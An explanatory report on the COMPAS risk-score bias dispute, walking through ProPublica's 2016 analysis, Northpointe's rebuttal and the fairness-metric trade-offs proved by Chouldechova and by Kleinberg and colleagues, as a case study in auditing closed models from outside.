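# The COMPAS Audit Dispute and What It Shows About Auditing Closed AI Models from Outside

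## What COMPAS is and what outsiders could see of it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a questionnaire and scoring program that courts, jails and probation agencies in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to commit a new offence. Its developer, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), sells it by subscription and keeps the scoring formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of defendants in one Florida county and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe used the same records to conclude the opposite, and researchers have argued over the analysis ever since. The dispute depends on what an outsider can establish about a model from its outputs, a question that also arises for today's closed AI models.

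### Who uses the scores

Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), its user manual, describes the tool as an aid to decisions about placement, supervision and case management. Agencies also use it for many other decisions. Broward County, Florida, the county at the centre of the dispute, used it mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Chippewa County, Wisconsin, offers a COMPAS assessment to people being considered for treatment, a recovery court or a deferred guilty plea, according to its October 2025 referral form (Chippewa County, 2025). Staff at the Bernalillo County jail in New Mexico run COMPAS within 72 hours of a person's admission to help set one of nine custody levels, according to Severson's (2026) draft report for the jail, *Validation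 of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*.

The dispute concerns two of the program's scores. The general score estimates the risk of any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and the violent score estimates the risk of a new offence against a person. Northpointe developed both on people awaiting sentence or on probation, but Broward County applied them to people at an earlier stage. Neither score decides a case by itself. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases and encourages them to override it when they do.

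### From 137 questions to one label

The full questionnaire has 137 items and takes about an hour, including an interview, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, a US Justice Department resource. Some items concern the person's record, such as the number of jail sentences of 30 days or more. Others rely on the person's own account, such as how many of their friends are gang members, how often they feel bored, and whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal". Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the items by scale.

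The software combines the answers into subscales, each covering one topic. Most subscales describe needs, such as money problems or social isolation, to help a probation officer draw up a plan, and are not used in the risk scores. By the count in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, the violent score uses 28 items and the general score uses 25. The company, equivant, later wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a critical article, that the risk assessment has "six inputs only".

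For the violent score, Northpointe printed the equation in the 2012 manual. With a single letter in place of each input's name, it reads:

> V = (A × −w) + (F × −w) + (H × w) + (E × w) + (N × w)

V is the violent score, A the person's current age and F the age at first arrest. The other three inputs are subscales: H covers past violent offences, E problems with work and schooling, and N past failures on probation or parole. Each w is a weight, which Northpointe set according to how strongly the input was associated with new offences against persons in its own study data. The manual uses the same letter for every weight, although the values presumably differ, and it doesn't give any of them. The minus signs mean that the score is lower for people who are older or were first arrested at a later age. Neither race nor the current charge is an input. Northpointe found the current charge to be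 of no use for predicting later violence in general.

A worked example in the manual illustrates how much age can affect the violence risk score. A man of 51, first arrested at 33, has five earlier arrests for assault, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence. He has never broken the terms of supervision. He scores 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, with otherwise the same record, he would score 8.

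The equation produces a raw score, which on the violent scale runs from about −4.1 to 1.9. To make it readable, the software converts it into a decile score from 1 to 10. Northpointe ranked the raw scores of a reference population, which it calls a norm group, and divided the ranking into ten roughly equal parts. A person's decile score is the number of the part that contains their raw score. The composite norm group has 7,381 people, drawn from more than 30,000 assessments made in 2004 and 2005. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. On the violent scale, any raw score above −2.0 is at least medium in the composite group, and any above −1.2 is high.

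A decile score is a person's rank relative to a norm group. An 8 means that about 70% of the group scored lower, not that the person has an 80% chance of a new offence. The agency chooses the norm group from eight that differ by sex and by setting (prison and parole, jail, probation, or a composite), so the same raw score can produce different deciles in different places.

A reader can use these cut-offs to learn a little about the secret weights. If the composite table applies to the man in the example, his move from decile 3 to decile 8 is a rise of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 raw points, which is the combined effect of 26 years of age and 17 years of age at first arrest. This calculation cannot separate the two weights, and it holds only if age enters the formula linearly, which researchers later disputed.

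### Three kinds of access

An auditor who works from recorded outputs has the scores that a model produced in past use. The auditor cannot choose the inputs and may not see them. Query access lets an auditor choose inputs, send them to the model, and read the outputs. With query access to COMPAS, an auditor could quickly find the shape of the age term by submitting the same questionnaire fifty times, changing only the age, and plotting the scores. Internal access covers the vendor's formula and weights, the data behind them, logs, usage records, and staff who can explain them.

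To measure how often the people COMPAS labelled went on to reoffend, an auditor needs real scores and real outcomes. Queries would show only how the formula responds to an answer. Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It then matched these people by name and date of birth to public court records, which gave their earlier offences and any later ones.

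ProPublica did not have the questionnaires. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) later added county probation data to ProPublica's files and counted how many of the items behind each relevant subscale they could work out from the combined data.

| Subscale | Score it feeds | Items outsiders could compute |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
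| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |
| Vocational/educational | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |

Outsiders could reconstruct 15 of the 40 items, because public records cover arrests and sentences but not answers about work, school and drugs. None of the 15 came from the one subscale used in both scores. Outsiders also lacked the weights, which according to Severson were still proprietary in January 2026.

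### The statistics, in an invented town

The COMPAS dispute depends on a few statistical ideas, which a small example can explain. In this example, a town has 200 defendants, 100 from the Northside and 100 from the Southside. A secret rule labels each defendant higher risk or low risk. An auditor knows each person's label, age group and side of town, and waits two years to see who reoffends.

| | Northside | Southside |
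|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, reoffended | 42 | 18 |
| Higher-risk label, did not reoffend | 28 | 12 |
| Low-risk label, reoffended | 8 | 22 |
| Low-risk label, did not reoffend | 22 | 48 |

These four cells make up an error table, and all the usual measures are fractions calculated from them. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends, which is 50% on the Northside and 40% on the Southside. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were labeled higher risk, which is 28 of 50 Northsiders (56%) and 12 of 60 Southsiders (20%). The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were labeled low risk, which is 8 of 50 Northsiders (16%) and 22 of 40 Southsiders (55%). The positive predictive value is the share of people labeled higher risk who reoffended, which is 60% in both groups.

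The same table therefore supports both ProPublica's complaint, which was based on error rates, and Northpointe's defence, which was based on predictive values. Neither calculation requires knowing the formula. With sound records and an agreed definition of reoffending, an outsider can establish these figures as firmly as the vendor can.

The error table does not explain why the Northside gets more higher-risk labels, 70 against 30. Age is an obvious candidate, since Northsiders in this town are much younger. To control for age is to compare people within the same age group:

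| Labelled higher risk | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| 25 and over | 10 of 20 | 20 of 80 |

Statisticians usually make this comparison in odds, the number of people with the label divided by the number without it. Among the under-25s, the odds are 60 to 20, or 3, on the Northside and 10 to 10, or 1, on the Southside, which gives an odds ratio of 3. Among older people, the odds are 1 on the Northside and 1/3 on the Southside, so the ratio is also 3. If the auditor had ignored age, the ratio would have been 5.4, so age accounts for part of the gap but not all of it.

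With many variables the tables become too thin to read, and a logistic regression does the job instead. It predicts the logarithm of the odds as a sum of terms, one for each variable. For this town the fitted equation is

log odds of the higher-risk label = −1.10 + 1.10 × (under 25) + 1.10 × (Northside)

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it does not. Raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient turns the coefficient into an odds ratio, and *e* to the power 1.10 is 3. In the COMPAS studies the race coefficient takes the place of the Northside term. It is easy to misread. Tripled odds do not make a label three times as likely: among the under-25s, 75% of Northsiders have it against 50% of Southsiders, which is one and a half times as many.

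An auditor might now report that the rule penalises Northsiders even after controlling for age. But suppose the town then publishes the rule, which labels everyone under 22 higher risk, along with anyone older who has no job. The rule doesn't use side of town. The auditor calculated correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about the rule, for a different reason in each age group.

Among the under-25s, the auditor got the functional form wrong, meaning the assumed shape of the relation between age and the label. The auditor used a single step at 25, but the real step is at 22. Sixty of the 80 young Northsiders are under 22, compared with 10 of the 20 young Southsiders, and everyone aged 22 to 24 has a job. With the step at 22, no gap remains in this age group. With the step at 25, an effect of age shows up in the coefficient for side of town. Rudin and colleagues later argued that ProPublica's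 finding on race came from a mistake of this kind.

Among the older defendants, the problem is that the auditor has no data on employment. Half of the older Northsiders have no job, compared with a quarter of the older Southsiders. A missing input distorts a group's coefficient if it affects the score and still differs between the groups after the auditor has accounted for the listed variables. By Northpointe's own description, the vocational/educational subscale affects the score, but nobody without the questionnaires could check whether it still differed between the groups in Broward County after that adjustment. Missing inputs can also distort the coefficients of variables that the auditor does have. If younger defendants are more often out of work, the age coefficient in a regression without employment data will include some of the effect of unemployment.

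Adding the employment column would correct the account of how the town's rule works, but it would not show that the rule is fair. Joblessness is twice as common among the older Northsiders, and a critic could reasonably object to a rule that counts it against them. That objection is about what should go into a score, so it would stand even if the coefficient for side of town were zero.

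## May 2016: ProPublica's analysis of the scores

ProPublica published its findings on 23 May 2016 in a news story, *Machine Bias*, with a separate article on the methods. The story opened with two people from Broward County. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80. She had four juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS scored her 8. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 when he shoplifted tools worth $86. He had spent five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS scored him 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

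The cases of Borden and Prater illustrate the complaint but can't establish its cause, because the two differ by 23 years in age as well as by race. In Northpointe's worked example for the violent score, a younger age and an earlier first arrest were enough to raise the score from 3 to 8. The reporters needed the records of thousands of defendants to get beyond individual cases.

### Building the data set

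Researchers had already compared COMPAS's accuracy across races. In a 2009 study, Northpointe found it 67% accurate for Black men and 69% accurate for white men, and a Florida State University team that studied Broward County in 2010 judged the accuracy "equivalent". According to ProPublica, neither study examined whether people of one race were more likely to be wrongly labelled higher risk. The reporters borrowed a method for testing this from a 2006 study of another risk tool, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army tabulated errors for 532 men on a work-release programme. The tool had wrongly classed 42.7% of the African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men.

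ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and falls under Florida's strong open-records laws. The reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, covering the period up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website to learn what the 11,757 people assessed before trial did next. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state, and used the sheriff's classification of each person's race.

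ProPublica matched scores to records by name and date of birth, as the Florida State team had, and some matches were wrong because a record contained a misspelling or an incorrect date. In a random sample of 400 cases, 15 people were matched incorrectly, an error rate of 3.75% with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. If the same rate holds throughout, about 270 of the 7,214 people in the main error table have someone else's record attached to their score. Errors of this size could not produce the large gaps described below unless they fell very unevenly by race, and ProPublica published only an overall error rate, not rates by race.

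ProPublica also had to define reoffending. Northpointe's 2009 study had counted any fingerprintable arrest that led to a charge and a court filing. ProPublica took this to mean a new criminal offence that resulted in a jail booking. It left out traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for crimes that predated the assessment. To tell a new offence from the old one, the reporters had to find the case that led to the assessment. They looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment date and removed people for whom they found none.

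For violent reoffending, ProPublica used the FBI's definition of violent crime, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. This is narrower than the "offence against a person" that the violent score is meant to predict, because it omits simple assault. Some people whom the score rated correctly by Northpointe's definition would therefore count as errors in ProPublica's analysis.

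Both definitions depend on what police and prosecutors did. *Predicting Crime*, a chapter of the online course Elements of Data Science, repeats the audit and distinguishes committing a crime from being charged with one. Whether someone is charged depends on where police patrol, whether witnesses cooperate and what prosecutors decide, and each of these probably varies with the defendant's race. ProPublica's data can't separate committing a crime from being charged with one, and neither can Northpointe's, since the company also defined reoffending by arrests and charges.

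The different parts of the analysis used different numbers of people:

| People | Who they are | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 18,610 | Everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | Starting point |
| 11,757 | Those assessed before trial | Matching to court records |
| 7,214 | Those with a two-year outcome | Error tables, general score |
| 6,172 | Those who also have a usable case | Regression, general score |
| 6,454 | Those with a two-year violent outcome | Error tables, violent score |
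| 4,020 | A smaller group with usable cases | Regression, violent score |

ProPublica recorded a two-year outcome only for people who had either reoffended within two years or spent at least two years outside jail and prison. The court records stop in April 2016, so someone assessed in late 2014 could qualify only by reoffending. Later researchers examined this flaw.

ProPublica removed another 1,042 people for its regression, reducing the sample from 7,214 to 6,172, because the regression required details of the original charge and the error tables did not. D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a replication from the University of California, Berkeley, lists the grounds for removal: no charge within 30 days of the assessment, no matching case, or an ordinary traffic offence.

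### Counting the errors

For the general score's error tables, ProPublica labeled everyone with a decile score of 5 or more as higher risk and counted how many people with each label reoffended, which requires no statistical model.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk label, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
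| Low-risk label, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had the higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901 reoffenders) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966). The errors thus tended to overstate risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants.

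The violent score showed a similar pattern. Its false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38% and 63%.

Elements of Data Science reproduced every cell of the table above from the published file. The gap between the races also remains without the 1,042 people whom the regression left out. In that smaller sample of 6,172, the false positive rates are 42% and 22% and the false negative rates are 28% and 50%, according to Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a software toolkit for checking the fairness of algorithms. Northpointe disputed whether these were the right fractions to compute, since the share of higher-risk labels that proved correct was similar for both races (63% and 59%).

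### The regression behind the race finding

An error table doesn't show whether something other than race accounts for the difference. In the regression sample, 58% of Black defendants had the higher-risk label, compared with 33% of white defendants. To find out how much of this gap would remain between otherwise similar people, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the general score. Leaving out the terms for Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other defendants, the result was:

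> log odds of the higher-risk label = −1.526 + 0.477 × (Black) + 1.308 × (under 25) − 1.356 × (over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) + 0.221 × (female) − 0.311 × (misdemeanour charge) + 0.686 × (reoffended within two years)

The number of prior offences is a count, so each additional offence adds 0.269 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by about 1.31, whether it is a person's first or fifteenth.

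Age enters as three bins, with 1,347 people under 25, 3,532 aged 25 to 45 and 1,293 over 45. The middle bin is the baseline for the other two, so it has no term of its own. Relative to that baseline, being under 25 multiplies the odds of the label by 3.7, and being over 45 cuts them to about a quarter. Differences in age between 25 and 45 don't change the estimated odds.

ProPublica included the final term, later reoffending, to adjust for Black defendants' higher overall rate of reoffending. A score cannot depend on an offence that has not happened yet, so using the later outcome as an explanatory variable makes this a reverse regression. The direction of the regression became a separate dispute in July 2016.

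The same term links the regression to the error tables, because false positive rates are calculated among people who did not reoffend and false negative rates among people who did. The rates that Responsibly calculated give an odds ratio between Black and white defendants of about 2.6 among non-reoffenders and 2.5 among reoffenders. When the regression also accounts for age, sex, prior offences and the type of charge, the odds ratio is *e* to the power 0.477, or 1.61. These controls account for much of the gap in errors, but a substantial part remains.

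Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining racial difference. In D-Lab's replication, the 95% confidence interval for the race coefficient runs from 0.34 to 0.61, or odds ratios of 1.41 to 1.85. But the interval measures only sampling error. It would be just as narrow if the equation had the wrong form, for example by handling age badly, or lacked an important variable.

### How 0.477 became "45 percent more likely"

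Most readers do not think in odds, so ProPublica reported the finding in terms of likelihood, saying that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The methods article gives the coefficient and the percentage but not the calculation that connects them. D-Lab reproduces that calculation, starting from the regression's constant.

The constant, −1.526, is the log odds of the higher-risk label when every bracket is zero. That describes a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, who has no prior offences and did not reoffend within two years. His odds are *e* to the power −1.526, or 0.217, so his probability of getting the label is 0.217 / 1.217, or 17.9%. For a Black man who is the same in every other respect, the log odds are −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049. His odds are therefore 0.350 and his probability is 25.9%, which is 1.45 times the white man's.

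The general formula is:

> ratio of probabilities = OR / (1 − p + p × OR)

OR is the odds ratio, here 1.61, and p is the white defendant's probability of getting the label. The ratio of probabilities is close to the odds ratio when p is close to zero. It shrinks towards 1 as p rises towards 1, because a label that nearly everyone has cannot become much more common. The regression uses the same odds ratio for all defendants, but the ratio of probabilities varies with p.

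The next table shows how much this matters. All the men in it were charged with a felony and did not reoffend. Only the row for men aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences matches a figure ProPublica published. The other rows are new calculations that apply the same steps to ProPublica's coefficients.

| Age | Prior offences | White | Black | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45 | 0 | 5.3% | 8.3% | 1.56 | 3 points |
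| 25 to 45 | 0 | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 | 8 points |
| Under 25 | 0 | 44.6% | 56.4% | 1.27 | 12 points |
| 25 to 45 | 5 | 45.5% | 57.3% | 1.26 | 12 points |
| 25 to 45 | 10 | 76.2% | 83.8% | 1.10 | 8 points |

The "45 percent more likely" figure falls to 26% for a man with five prior offences and to 10% for a man with ten. The headline did not simply exaggerate the disparity, because the absolute difference is larger for men with five prior offences than for men with no record. Among men with five, about 12 more of every 100 Black men than of every 100 white men would have the higher-risk label, compared with 8 more among men with no record.

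The headline figure for the violent score has the same limitation to a greater degree. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher violent score. That figure compares probabilities of 17.0% for Black men and 9.6% for white men, all aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences. In this regression, being under 25 raises the probability so much that it is 71% for an otherwise identical white man and 83% for a Black man, who is then 16% more likely to get a higher score.

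An analyst could get a single figure for the whole sample by computing every defendant's probability twice, once as if the person were white and once as if the person were Black, and comparing the two averages. The formula gives a rough estimate of the resulting ratio, 1.34, when p is set to 33%, the share of white defendants who had the label.

ProPublica left all of this out of its news story. It wrote that Black defendants were 45% more likely to be predicted to commit a future crime, without mentioning a reference person. It also described the regression as a test that "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. The method doesn't support a claim that strong, because inputs missing from the regression can also affect the race coefficient.

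### Which choices had reasons behind them

Every step above involved a decision that another analyst might have made differently. ProPublica explained some of these decisions and not others.

| Choice | Reason given | Alternative reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 5 or more count as higher risk | Northpointe's manual | High scores only, in the error tables |
| Two-year follow-up | Northpointe's manual and a study of federal prisoners | A survival model with varying follow-up |
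| Reoffending means a new offence with a jail booking | Northpointe's 2009 definition | None |
| List of controls | A general need to account for demographic and behavioural factors | None |
| Three age bins | None | None |
| Percentages calculated for the reference person | None | None |

The two-year follow-up period has the best support. It matches the period in Northpointe's manual, so ProPublica judged the scores by the company's own standard. ProPublica also cited a US Sentencing Commission study of 25,000 federal prisoners, in which most of those who reoffended did so within two years of release.

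The reason for the cut-off is weaker. Northpointe's manual notes that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies than low scores". But in Broward County the scores went to judges deciding on pretrial release, and a remark about supervision agencies doesn't show how a judge would read a 5. Elements of Data Science calls the threshold arbitrary. ProPublica also tested counting only scores of 8 or more. The false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew from about two to about three.

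The cut-off also affected how harsh the story sounded. ProPublica reported that only 20% of the people "predicted to commit violent crimes" went on to do so. This group included everyone with a medium score, although that score is a rank, not a forecast of violent crime. The 20% was also nearly double the rate among all the defendants in that table, 11% of whom committed a new violent offence.

An early printing of the methods article, dated 24 May 2016, described scores of 1 to 3 as low and 4 to 7 as medium. ProPublica later changed these ranges to 1 to 4 and 5 to 7. The mistake was only in the wording, since Elements of Data Science obtained the published counts by setting the cutoff between 4 and 5.

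ProPublica could control only for factors in the public records. The day before publication, Northpointe told the reporters that its formula for predicting future crime included factors such as education and whether the defendant had a job, but it withheld the calculations. ProPublica reported this in the story. Its regression controls for neither factor, so some of the 0.477 coefficient may reflect education or employment.

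ProPublica grouped defendants into age bins, although its data file contains each defendant's exact age. It did not explain why it set the cutoffs at 25 and 45 or report whether other cutoffs changed the race coefficient. The choice of cutoffs was worth testing because age was the strongest predictor of a higher score in both regressions. ProPublica had put its data and calculations online, so outsiders could run the test themselves, and from 2018 researchers used those files to challenge how it had handled age.

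## July 2016 to 2017: the company's reply and the arithmetic of error rates

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a 37-page critique. A web summary, Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company objected to the direction of ProPublica's regression. It also offered a defence that didn't need a regression, dividing ProPublica's error counts by different totals.

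### The same errors over different totals

ProPublica had asked what share of the people who did not reoffend were labeled higher-risk, while Northpointe asked what share of the people labeled higher-risk did not reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label: share who did not reoffend | 37% (805 of 2,174) | 41% (349 of 854) |
| Low-risk label: share who reoffended | 35% (532 of 1,522) | 29% (461 of 1,600) |

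Northpointe argued that a judge knows a defendant's risk label but not whether the defendant will reoffend. If the label is wrong about equally often for both races, the judge can interpret it the same way for everyone. A false positive rate is calculated only among people already known not to have reoffended, and Northpointe dismissed such figures as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

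In both rows of the table, Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label. By this measure, the labels slightly understated Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', which runs against ProPublica's complaint. Part of the reason may be that each label covers several deciles. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) compared the races one decile at a time and found similar reoffending rates. Among defendants who scored 7, for instance, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended. A score is called calibrated when people with the same score reoffend at similar rates whatever their race. Even with a calibrated score, the rates for a whole label can differ if one group has more of its members near the top of the label's range.

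Northpointe also compared how well the general score ranked people within each race, using a measure called the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant of the same race who did not, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Northpointe reported 0.69 for both Black and white defendants.

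Equal AUCs are weaker evidence than they may appear, because the AUC for Black defendants compares them only with one another. Suppose someone added two points to every Black defendant's score and let the scale run to 12. Their ranking and their AUC of 0.69 would stay the same, but many more of those who never reoffended would get the higher-risk label.

### ProPublica's replies

ProPublica stood by its findings and published two replies, one for general readers and one on the technical points. Accused of inflating the false positive rate by counting medium scores as higher risk, it answered that the disparity was starker without them, since the ratio between the races' rates then rose from about two to about three. But the gap in percentage points roughly halved, from 21 to 11. The disparity appears at both cut-offs, though the choice of cut-off affects how large it looks.

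Northpointe had also suggested that the decile scores might come from different norm groups, which would move the cut-off. ProPublica replied that it had used the labels Northpointe's software assigned, which is a sufficient answer for an audit of what courts received.

ProPublica's third reply, which cited likelihood ratios, was mistaken. A likelihood ratio here is the share of reoffenders who got a higher score divided by the share of non-reoffenders who did. From ProPublica's own counts, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its data, 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, against 63% of Black defendants. The ratio is the factor by which a higher score multiplies the odds of reoffending, and the starting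 odds were 1.06 for Black defendants (1,901 to 1,795) and 0.65 for white defendants (966 to 1,488). Multiplying gives odds of 1.70 and 1.45, which correspond to 63% and 59%. A higher score multiplied white defendants' odds by more, but from a lower starting point.

The share of non-reoffenders who were labeled higher risk is easy to confuse with the share of defendants labeled higher risk who did not reoffend. Northpointe had accused ProPublica of presenting one kind of error rate as the other, and ProPublica denied it. Yet ProPublica's reply for general readers described 1,488 white defendants as "categorized as higher risk" and said that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified. The 1,488 were the white defendants who did not reoffend, and only 854 white defendants were labeled higher risk. Among Black defendants with that label, 37% did not reoffend.

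ProPublica's reply also compared the share of defendants COMPAS rated higher risk with the share who reoffended. COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% reoffended. ProPublica concluded that the group included too many Black defendants and too few white ones. This argument does depend on the cut-off. In September 2016, three researchers published error tables for a slightly smaller sample, counting only high scores as higher risk. In those tables, 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants have the label, far below the share who reoffended in either group.

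### The criticism by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

Those tables come from *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, an article by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in the journal *Federal Probation*. None of the three worked for Northpointe, and they wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS. But they feared that the story would discourage the use of risk assessment in sentencing reform, and Lowenkamp worked at the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, which had developed its own risk tool.

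Flores and colleagues argued that ProPublica had ignored an established way of testing for bias. Under professional standards for educational and psychological tests, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. A difference in average scores is not enough. They took the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression sample and predicted rearrest from the decile score, age, sex and race. Before they added the score, the odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Among people with the same score, age and sex, the ratio fell to 1.09, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each extra decile multiplied the odds by 1.30, and this did not differ measurably by race. The AUCs were 0.70 for Black and 0.69 for white defendants, much as Northpointe had reported.

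The results for the violent score were less even. Among people with a high score, 47% of Black and 38% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence, and Black defendants also had the higher rate in the low and medium categories. Adjusted for score, age and sex, the odds ratio for race was 1.24, again not statistically significant. If the score was biased by these standards, it understated the risk of Black defendants.

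Some of their other objections are weaker. They complained that ProPublica had tested the scores on people awaiting trial, for whom Northpointe had not designed them. But Broward County was using the scores on those people, and an audit of a tool in use has to test it on the people it is used on. They also recommended calculating error rates at two cut-offs, and said the results cast doubt on ProPublica's conclusion. But in their own tables, the false positive rate for Black defendants is about twice the white rate at the lower cut-off and nearly three times the white rate at the higher one.

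They had a stronger objection to another ProPublica result, which came from a model of the time until reoffending. Based on a p-value of 0.0578, ProPublica had reported that the score was worse at separating riskier from less risky defendants when they were Black. In a sample of more than 10,000 people, even trivial differences tend to produce p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a result that misses it is weak evidence of a difference.

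### Chouldechova's identity

By the autumn of 2016 it was clear that both sides' figures were arithmetically right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they are connected. Write *p* for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people:

1. There are *p* × *N* reoffenders, of whom *p* × *N* × (1 − FNR) have the higher-risk label. These are the correct labels.
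2. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.75, for example, there is one wrong label for every three correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who did not reoffend.

*N* cancels out, which leaves:

> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

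The Broward County figures give back ProPublica's result:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| PPV | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| FPR (product of the second, fourth and fifth rows) | 45% | 23% |

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. If the label had been right 59% of the time for both races and had missed 48% of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants (1.059 × 0.691 × 0.523) and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe had called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. The identity supports Northpointe's claim that an imbalance would arise,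 but it does not establish that a rule with equal predictive values is unbiased.

A designer who wants different error rates must accept a trade-off. The designer could keep the PPV equal and lower the Black false positive rate to 23%, but by the identity, the label would then miss about 68% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% under the actual scores. Chouldechova thought it preferable, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group.

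Chouldechova tried this on the Broward data, according to ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*. When the scores were wrong equally often about both races, the label was right for 69% of the Black defendants who had it, up from 63%, and remained right for 59% of the white defendants who had it. The article does not give the share of reoffenders the label would miss, but the identity allows an estimate. With a PPV of 69% and a false positive rate of 23%, the label would miss about 51% of Black reoffenders. Roughly 380 fewer Black defendants who did not reoffend would get the higher-risk label, and roughly 430 more who did reoffend would be labelled low risk. The bias in the headline is therefore inevitable only if the designer insists on equal predictive values.

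### What Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved

Chouldechova's identity concerns a label with a single cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set out three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend.
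- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that no scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The invented town from the start of this report, where 50% of Northsiders and 40% of Southsiders reoffend, is enough to show why. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same on both sides of town. Calibration makes each side's overall average score equal to its base rate. So:

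> Northside: 0.5 = 0.5 × y + 0.5 × x
>
> Southside: 0.4 = 0.4 × y + 0.6 × x

The first equation gives *x* = 1 − *y*, and the second gives *x* = ⅔ × (1 − *y*). Both can hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so everyone who will reoffend must score 1 and everyone else must score 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and a designer could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, although that score would be useless for telling people apart.

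Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. COMPAS in Broward County was not close to either, because the base rates were 12 percentage points apart and the AUC was 0.69. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a human official's judgement.

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) traces the conflict to the literature on employment and aptitude tests, where Hunter and Schmidt described it in 1976.

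### The case for each measure

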